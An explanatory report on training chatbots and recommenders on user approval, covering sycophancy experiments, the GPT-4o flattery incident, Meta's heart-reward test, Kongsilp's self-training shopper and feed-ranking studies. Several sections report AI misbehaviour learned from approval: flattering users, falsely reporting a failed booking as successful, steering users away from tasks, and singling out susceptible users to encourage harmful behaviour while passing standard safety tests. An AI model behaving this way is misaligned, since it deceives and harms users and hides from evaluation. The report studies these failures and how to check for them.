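Waiting for agreement means that most notes never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health-related posts and found that 87.9 per cent never got enough votes to leave the category "Needs More Ratings". The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the vote took another 7.2 hours. Notes stay hidden partly because the penalties pull their scores towards zero when they have few ratings. In the early data behind *Birdwatch*, half of the notes had four ratings or fewer.

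A recommender or chat assistant could use the same model to reward answers that users across groups like. This would make it harder to score well by pleasing only one group, but it would not help the students who need Pell Grant information. Low-income users would approve of that information and high-income users would not, so the model would attribute the approval to viewpoint. Requiring agreement across groups makes sense for a note that everyone will see under a post, but much less sense for advice that only one person will read.

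## Testing whether approval tracks quality

All of these objectives train a system to earn more approval. That improves the system only if users approve of good work more often than bad work, and they might not, for three common reasons. Users tend to prefer answers that agree with them. They often thank an assistant for trying, out of politeness, even when it fails. And they sometimes can't see the outcome, as when an assistant reports that it has booked a table but the restaurant has no record of it.

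Collecting more ratings doesn't help, just as it doesn't help with the bias in who responds. Suppose people ask whether they can safely leave cooked rice on the counter overnight. If 70 per cent of them like a cheerful yes and 50 per cent like an accurate no, a reward model trained on these ratings will score the wrong answer higher, even if it has a million ratings and predicts perfectly what users will press.

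### Why sycophancy earns higher ratings

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is and how people rate it. The researchers gave 11 language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts that asked for advice or described questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. 2,000 of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases.

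The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

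The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy on each answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
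| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of participants who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had not.

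The difference in rated quality was only 9 to 15 per cent, but training can amplify it. Suppose half of a model's replies are sycophantic, with an average rating of 5.5, and the rest average 5.0. The baseline is then 5.25, so sycophantic replies get an average push of +0.25 and the others −0.25. The model becomes steadily more sycophantic unless another reward outweighs this one.

Whether the advice had a warm or neutral tone made no significant difference to how much it changed people's judgments. People who thought an AI had written the advice rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. A company is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by making its chatbot's tone more neutral or by labelling its advice as AI-generated.

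The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no balanced reply, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore don't show that users prefer flattery to tactful criticism. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chat, in which people might change their minds. No outsider judged each participant's own conflict, and some participants may have been in the right, so the imagined conflicts are better evidence that people reward bad advice.

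### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

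OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding another reward can weaken the primary reward's influence without changing it. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a reward based on thumbs ratings scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has half the weight of the primary reward, the honest answer wins by 1.10 to 0.95. If it has twice the weight, the flattering answer wins by 2.3 to 2.0. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

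The incident does not isolate the effect of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem. The company also said the ratings are often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

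Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update based on users' reactions.

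The A/B tests measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. All three measures could have improved if training had taught the model to please users at their own expense. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises New York Times reporting, the version won its A/B tests because users returned more often, while the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic adviser, so return visits are not an independent check on approval.

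OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the incident, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to train the model away from sycophancy and let more users test updates before release. In its second post, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results were good.

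#### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company had changed how it used feedback, without specifying the change, and was working on measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also says the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from the same week, describes a more specific remedy. OpenAI scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. If OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, these figures could miss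 any sycophancy that the graders don't detect.

OpenAI did not say in either document whether thumbs were still a reward for its language models, but it did continue to train on some form of approval. It trained the router that GPT-5 launched with, which chooses a model for each request, partly on how often users preferred a response and partly on measured correctness. The company later made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. It said in the announcement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a copy a user posted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

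OpenAI also uses paid raters. *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an account of a 404 Media investigation in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, reports that they read real ChatGPT conversations and score answers from 1 to 7, under guidelines that count excessive flattery as a fault. Raters have less reason than users to enjoy the flattery, since it is directed at someone else, but they can share users' other blind spots.

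### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions isolates the effect of training for approval better than the GPT-4o incident does. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, then compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

| Result | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
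|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase raised the chatbot's rate from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The 9.7 per cent increase is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

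The goodbyes arose because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model could raise its predicted score by saying goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes did so repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

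The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling accurate from inaccurate answers, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Yet its scores closely tracked how often users gave hearts, so a team can predict approval well and still know little about whether the answers are correct.

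Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who already liked the chatbot would probably give more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return. For the goodbyes, the researchers suggest counting the heart score only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores.

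### Harm that averages can hide

Meta's A/B test reported averages over all users, which can look good even if a system treats a few people badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with KTO on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

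In one experiment with simulated conversations about personal problems, a small share of users were susceptible, meaning that they approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from background information in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. A sycophancy test without that information would be unlikely to trigger the behaviour, and the model's scores on existing sycophancy and toxicity tests were no different from before training.

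In another set of conversations, the assistant tried to book something for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to report a successful booking instead. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false reports stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

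They also mixed in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training examples. This improved the model's scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, so a team that looked only at those scores would have wrongly thought it had solved the problem.

Williams and colleagues programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward it. They do show that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of such users if the conversation contains clues to who they are.

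### A model trained each night on users' reactions

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied polite reactions and hidden outcomes over much longer periods, also with simulated users. In most experiments, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for a user in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It handled 30 requests a day, and the user reacted to each attempt in words. A judge decided which attempts to accept, and each night the model trained to imitate the accepted ones. Kongsilp calls each run a life and ran 127 lives, the longest lasting a year.

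Regular tests on 50 separate requests scored how well the model's purchases matched what users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model started at about 13, mainly because it completed a purchase in only 19 per cent of test tasks. When it was judged by the true outcome, it completed a purchase in 99 per cent of tasks by day 14, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The scores in these lives therefore mostly reflected whether the model learned to complete a purchase, and in the lives that collapsed, it stopped doing so.

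The table gives the average score on day 14. "Plain" users reacted to each outcome with a fixed kind of sentence or stayed silent. "Realistic" users could also be vague, give up politely or move on without comment.

| Who or what accepted the attempts | Users | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---:|
| The true outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
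| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | Plain | 14.2 |
| First reaction reader | Plain | 39.7 |
| Second reaction reader | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Third reaction reader | Realistic | 45.1 |

Training on the true outcome gives an upper bound, since a deployed system usually wouldn't know that outcome. When the model judged its own work, it improved for several days and then declined. For a year, Kongsilp continued the version that also used the user's words. Its average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5, while a model trained on true outcomes ended at 61.

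#### When thanks counted as success

A reaction reader is a separate small model that classifies what the user said and did next. Its input doesn't include the result, and its training stops before a life begins, so the shopping model can't influence the reader's judgments. Kongsilp's readers classified each reaction as a clear or qualified yes, a clear or qualified no, or unclear. After a yes, the attempt became a training example. After a no, the shopping model got one retry. It learned nothing from unclear reactions.

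The first reader worked fairly well with plain users. It accepted only 0 to 7 examples per life in two weeks, compared with about 250 to 270 for the true outcome, but four of its five lives still reached scores of 34 to 59. In a separate check, however, it treated warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise.

Kongsilp trained the second reader on a wider range of reactions, labelled by a larger language model, and tested it with realistic users. Three of its five lives collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In one case, a user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score, so the model trained on the failed attempt.

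Each of the three lives had accepted between one and three polite give-ups like this on the first night. The damage then grew, because a model that doesn't buy anything fails more often, and some users thank it for those failures too. Failures made up at least 96 per cent of the examples these lives learned from. The other two lives reached 55 and 57, so the average of 22.5 across all five isn't close to any single result.

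#### Asking first whether there is a verdict

The third reader first judged whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and then whether that verdict was good or bad. "Perfect, exactly what I needed" counted as a clear verdict, while sarcasm, silence, thanks for trying and "I guess that'll do" did not.

Kongsilp compared the second and third readers on 2,622 recorded reactions. The share of give-ups and polite complaints counted as success fell from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent, but the share of plain acceptances counted as a yes also fell, from 70 to 59 per cent.

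On day 14, four of the third reader's five lives scored between 53 and 60, close to the 62 to 63 that lives trained on true outcomes reached. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single answer on the first night in which the model politely gave up. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, when they were no better than lives in which the model judged itself.

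Failures made up only 2 to 10 per cent of the examples, so they don't explain this decline. A shortage of examples might explain it, because the reader accepted only 10 to 13 per cent of successful attempts, leaving about 2 examples a day compared with 20 or 21 for the true outcome. But lives under the first reader had even fewer examples and held their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing whether scarcity is the cause by limiting the true-outcome judge to 2 examples a day.

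Across 97 two-week lives, those with a larger share of failures among their accepted examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can only supply failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the lives started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives that used a reaction reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted any examples.

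Kongsilp designed the shoppers, and built the third reader after seeing the second one fail. The instructions for labelling the third reader's training data included a reaction almost identical to the one about the loafers. Its success with these shoppers is therefore weaker evidence than success with users Kongsilp hadn't designed would be.

#### When customers could not see the result

τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, provided such users. An agent deals with a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. The customer sees only the conversation, so a polite agent can use the wrong payment method or break a rule without the customer knowing. Kongsilp ran 30-day lives with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and with a larger one of 1.7 billion parameters.

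The third reader understood the customers correctly, but in 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer said thanks and that this was all they needed. The customer's verdict was clear and sincere, so a better reader of reactions would have made the same mistake.

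The larger model's overall success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent when it learned from customers' reactions. Misplaced thanks can't explain the whole decline, because the rate also fell to 13 per cent when the model learned only from true successes. About three-quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model got better at airline tasks but worse at others. With three lives for each judge, the gap between 4 and 13 per cent could be due to chance. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the final success rate was 35 per cent with true outcomes and 2 per cent with customers' reactions. The smaller model did slightly better overall with reactions (15 per cent) than with true outcomes (13 per cent).

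### How to check an approval signal

A team can take a random sample of outputs, including ones that users didn't rate, and find out which succeeded. Automated tests can check a program, a database can confirm a booking, and a doctor can review medical advice. For each type of task, the team then compares how often users approved of successes and of failures. In Kongsilp's retail conversations, customers seemed satisfied after 50 per cent of successes and 6 per cent of failures. For airline tasks the figures were 6 and 30 per cent, so customers seemed satisfied more often after failures. One likely reason is that the correct response to some airline requests is to refuse.

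The team also needs to know how often the system succeeds, because the same customers can provide good training data for a strong system and mostly bad data for a weak one. Suppose the system handles 1,000 retail tasks and customers react at the rates above. If it succeeds half the time, customers approve of 250 successes and 30 failures, so 11 per cent of the approved examples are failures. If it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, they approve of 25 successes and 57 failures, and the share of failures rises to 70 per cent.

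To test for sycophancy, the team can write questions with known answers and ask each one twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a false belief. If the model gets 180 out of 200 right when the question is neutral and 140 when the user states a false belief, the false beliefs have lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. The team can run the test before and after training on approval to see whether training made the problem worse. For personal advice, where there may be no correct answer, the team can count how often the model endorses behaviour that most people condemn, as Cheng and colleagues did.

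TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes an informal version of the test. ChatGPT partly agreed when asked to agree that social media had made people happier. When asked in a new conversation to agree that it had made them lonelier, ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes". The two answers could reflect a consistent view that social media does more harm than good, or just chance. A team running this test would need many questions and several answers to each.

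The test conversations should resemble real ones and include the kinds of personal information that users reveal. If a model misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users, a test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues recommend also inspecting suspicious outputs from the training conversations, since any targeting of particular users would have developed there.

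Before each round of training, the team can check a sample of the training examples and record the share that are failures. If 8 out of 100 are failures, the true share is probably between about 3 and 13 per cent. There is no universal safe limit. In Kongsilp's WebShop lives with a reaction reader, those with under 10 per cent failures scored between 34 and 60 on day 14, while six of the nine with at least 45 per cent collapsed. A new system needs the most careful checks in its first rounds, when each of its few examples has more influence.

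The labels should include "no verdict" for reactions that don't clearly judge the result, such as thanks for trying or a change of subject. The team can then leave these examples out of training instead of guessing their labels. Software that classifies reactions needs testing on polite complaints and sarcasm, which are difficult even for large models. The model that labelled Kongsilp's data classified about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, although it had generated them itself. The team should also track how many real successes are discarded, since a very cautious classifier may leave too little training data.

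If users can't see the outcome of a task, even a clear verdict from them should count as "no verdict" on whether it succeeded. The team can check the outcome directly or ask for a judgment later, for example after a customer has arrived at the airport and found out whether their booking exists. The customer's thanks at the end of the conversation may still be good evidence that the agent was courteous, and the team can record them as feedback on courtesy.

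## Asking about something other than liking

A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone. A company that wants to know whether the answer was true, clear or useful can ask that instead, and the user can still reply with one tap. It can also ask about several qualities separately, or wait to ask until the user knows how things turned out. These questions collect information that a like leaves out, but someone still has to decide how much each reply should count.

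### Changing the word on the button

A reader who finds an opponent's comment well argued may not want to "like" it, because a like suggests agreement. *Like, Recommend, or Respect?* (Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco, 2017) tested whether a different word on the button would help. A 2013 report by the same researchers for the Center for Media Engagement describes an experiment in which 780 American adults each read one of two news stories, about gay rights or about "right-to-work" laws, which let employees keep a job without paying union dues. Eight comments appeared below the story, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. A third of the participants saw a "Like" button beside each comment, a third saw "Recommend" and a third saw "Respect".

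On comments that supported gay rights, people clicked "Respect" an average of 1.69 times, "Recommend" 1.13 times and "Like" 1.02 times. On comments that supported right-to-work laws, the link between readers' views and their clicks was about a third as strong with "Respect" as with "Like". The wording made no difference to clicks on comments that opposed those laws. On comments that opposed gay rights, supporters of gay rights clicked "Respect" more than the other buttons, but the difference between "Respect" and "Like" fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

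A new button label can lead readers to approve of some comments from the other political side, though not reliably. Changing the label takes almost no effort, and participants spent about the same time on the comments whichever button they saw. But a click on "Respect" doesn't show that the reader agrees with the comment or believes it.

In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) chose labels related to accuracy. They showed 106 people 100 news posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true and half false. Participants could press any combination of "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust", or skip the post. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's averages for each button.

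| Button | Pressed on true posts (%) | Pressed on false posts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Like | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| Trust | 33.0 | 23.1 |
| Dislike | 22.0 | 25.4 |
| Distrust | 26.3 | 41.9 |

People used the trust buttons more often than the like buttons, and the trust buttons separated true posts from false ones better. They were still much less reliable than a fact-check, since participants trusted nearly a quarter of the false posts and distrusted about a quarter of the true ones. Democrats also used the trust buttons more accurately than Republicans, so the accuracy of the feedback depends on who gives it.

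#### Whether trust counts change what people share

Globig and colleagues then gave 288 new participants the same posts and let them share or skip each one. After sharing a post, most participants saw how many people had liked, disliked, trusted or distrusted it, depending on their group. One group saw no counts. The others believed the reactions were live, but the numbers came from the first experiment.

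When posts showed trust or distrust counts, the percentage of true posts that people shared was 18 points higher than the percentage of false posts they shared. The gap was 8.5 points with like or dislike counts and 8.4 with no counts. Another experiment showed 391 people positive and negative counts together, on 40 posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted about equally. The gap was 10.1 points with trust and distrust counts, 4.2 with like and dislike counts, and 0.8 with no counts. Both results held up in repeat experiments with new participants.

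A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that people shared fewer false posts. In the experiment with 288 people, the averages imply that they shared about 30 per cent of the false posts with like or dislike counts and about 22 per cent with trust or distrust counts. Trust counts also improved the mix of posts shared in the experiment with 391 people, but sharing of false posts rose from about 28 to 31 per cent, while sharing of true posts rose from about 33 to 41 per cent.

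All of this took place on a simulated platform, where participants had no followers to impress or opponents to punish. On a real network, people could press "distrust" on true posts that embarrass their side. A platform could guard against this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree, as X does with Community Notes.

### How much each button should count

Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". But the ranking formula it prepared in late 2017 gave all five the same weight, equal to five likes. Facebook took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression than a like would indicate, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation based on leaked documents.

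Before Facebook gave "angry" reactions five times the weight of likes, an employee asked whether the change would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Over the next three years, Facebook cut the weight of "angry" several times. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Facebook cut the weight of a reaction to one and a half times that of a like in 2020, and stopped counting "angry" in September of that year.

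Suppose one post gets 100 likes and another gets 20 likes and 30 angry faces. The table shows how they would score under each weight, leaving out the many other signals in Facebook's formula.

| Period | Weight of "angry" | Post with 100 likes | Post with 20 likes and 30 angry faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original formula | 5 | 100 | 170 |
| By December 2019 | 4 | 100 | 140 |
| During 2020 | 1.5 | 100 | 65 |
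| From September 2020 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The users press the same buttons in every row, but the angrier post scores higher under the first two weights and lower under the others. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had suggested that people could use the angry face on posts they disliked, but doing so helped those posts spread.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Nieman Lab reports that after Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

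Some staff had resisted weighting the reactions differently because it meant passing judgment on emotions. But equal weights also imply a judgment, that anger and love are equally good reasons to show a post to more people. Giving anger a weight of zero has a drawback too, because a report of a real injustice may make readers angry and still deserve a wide audience.

One weight per button may also be too crude. "Haha" is praise for a joke, but Facebook's researchers found that viewers considered civic posts with many "haha" reactions less trustworthy and less important. To allow for this, a company has to vary the weights by subject. Facebook did so with other signals in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop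 with academics and staff from seven large platforms, describes that change.

### Scoring several qualities

A company can have people score each answer for several qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, instead of offering a choice of reactions. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to cook dried kidney beans, which can make people ill if undercooked. Answer A gives the right boiling time in a dense, curt paragraph. Answer B is friendly and easy to follow, but the time is too short. Reviewers score both answers out of ten for each quality.

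| | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Answer B | 4 | 7 | 7 | 18 |

A system that stored only the totals would treat the two answers as equally good. The separate scores show that A needs rewriting and B needs correcting. They also let a team notice if an update has made the assistant friendlier but less accurate, even if the total stays the same.

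The assistant can still give the user only one answer. With weights of 50 per cent for accuracy, 30 for clarity and 20 for tone, A scores 6.7 and B scores 5.5. If accuracy and tone swap weights, A scores 5.5 and B scores 6.4. The team could instead reject any answer that scores below 6 for accuracy, which rules out B whatever the weights, but it would then have to choose that minimum. It can avoid such choices only when one answer is at least as good as the other on every quality.

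An early example for language models is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Zeqiu Wu and colleagues (2023). They trained separate reward models for problems such as irrelevance, factual errors and missing information, and applied some of the rewards to particular parts of an answer rather than to the whole answer. They could change the model's behaviour by combining the rewards differently.

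More recent methods often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. For an answer about cooking beans, the list might include "gives a safe boiling time" and "puts the steps in order". Each check can be yes-or-no and still identify a particular fault. Training usually combines the results into one reward, so unless the designer prevents it, an answer that fails the safety check can make up for it by passing several minor ones. Alternating between criteria and training on one at a time avoids fixed weights, but the designer then has to decide how long to spend on each.

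The weight given to each quality can matter as much as which qualities are scored. In Meta's experiment with hearts, tripling the weight of the heart score without changing which qualities were scored made the chatbot markedly less helpful.

Scoring several qualities takes longer than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so companies mostly rely on paid reviewers or language models to do it. The separate scores are useful only if reviewers judge each quality separately. If they mark down the accuracy of every answer whose tone they dislike, the company learns little more than it would from a single score. A team can check for this by including some rude but correct answers and seeing whether reviewers give them low accuracy scores.

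### Asking people what they want to see

Recommenders face a different problem from assistants, because people may click on a post, argue under it and still wish they hadn't seen it. Researchers distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people choose in practice, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter (now X) users recruited in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets in the user's normal feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on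 Twitter.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets. Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). People wanted to see the engagement feed's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed (0.18). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

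#### The side effect of giving people what they ask for

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each user's answers. They gave a tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed.

However, the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. A feed like this could feel more pleasant while leaving people with a narrower view of politics. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and the engagement feed in how the tweets made people feel about either side.

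The question may be partly responsible, because a user who says no to "tweets like this" might object to the insults, the politics or the subject, and the answer doesn't show which. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, people saw much less hostile content without seeing more from their own side. This worked because the scale had only three values, which produced many ties, and it required the designers to decide that hostility was undesirable.

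This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the new feed. The feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter had picked roughly half of them for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

#### Surveys on large platforms

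Platforms can't question people about every post, so they survey a small sample and train a model to predict the other answers. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already doing this. Facebook has asked users "Is this post worth your time?", and YouTube has asked viewers what they thought of a video. A company can show the survey to a random sample of users, so it doesn't have to rely on the small group who press most of the feedback buttons.

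The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the answers. Even so, they can be useful when they influence a very large number of rankings. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

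The wording of a survey matters at least as much as the label on a button. Workshop participants often got different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found that people rarely chose a rating below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube gave one survey four levels of praise, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one negative option.

Because wording affects the answers so much, a company can search for a question that gives the answers it wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that an innocuous question can help justify a more controversial decision to demote posts. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey served more to win acceptance for a judgment the company had already made than to find out independently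 what users wanted. The judgment may still be right, but a reviewer should ask which other questions the company tried.

Surveys about a whole platform rarely detect the effects of a change in ranking. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to test the new ranking formula that included the reaction weights, and found no difference in general well-being between those who had it and those who didn't. Workshop participants had more success with narrow questions, such as whether teenagers had received unwanted contact from strangers.

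A company may also have to accept a short-term loss of engagement before it can tell whether a change worked. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. A team that ended the test after three weeks would probably have dropped the change. Several platforms said at least one of their survey predictions was associated with people continuing to use the service, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

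#### When few people answer

Small services may struggle to get enough answers. POPROX, a research project in the United States, has sent subscribers a personalised daily newsletter of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Many subscribers read only the headlines, so their clicks are a poor measure of their satisfaction. The team therefore sends a short weekly survey, with one question for each thing it wants to measure, and rotates the topics over five weeks.

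*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports very low engagement with these surveys, without giving a rate, and says the team is considering incentives. The subscribers are unpaid volunteers who agreed to take part in research, so an ordinary company might find it even harder to get answers.

A platform with a billion users can learn a lot from a survey that one person in a hundred answers, as long as those people resemble the rest. At that rate, a newsletter with 2,000 readers would get 20 answers, too few to train a model or to compare two versions reliably. Its publisher would do better to put one question in the newsletter, where readers can answer with a tap, and to pay a small random sample of readers for fuller answers.

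### Asking after the outcome is known

Even a carefully worded question can come too early. When a shopper rates an assistant at the end of a conversation, the rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. If it falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper is still happy when they rate it and only finds out later.

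In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen the consequences. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and could harm customers, so they simulate the consequences instead. In their main experiments, a chatbot advised a shopper who could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see each product's price and features, while the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better.

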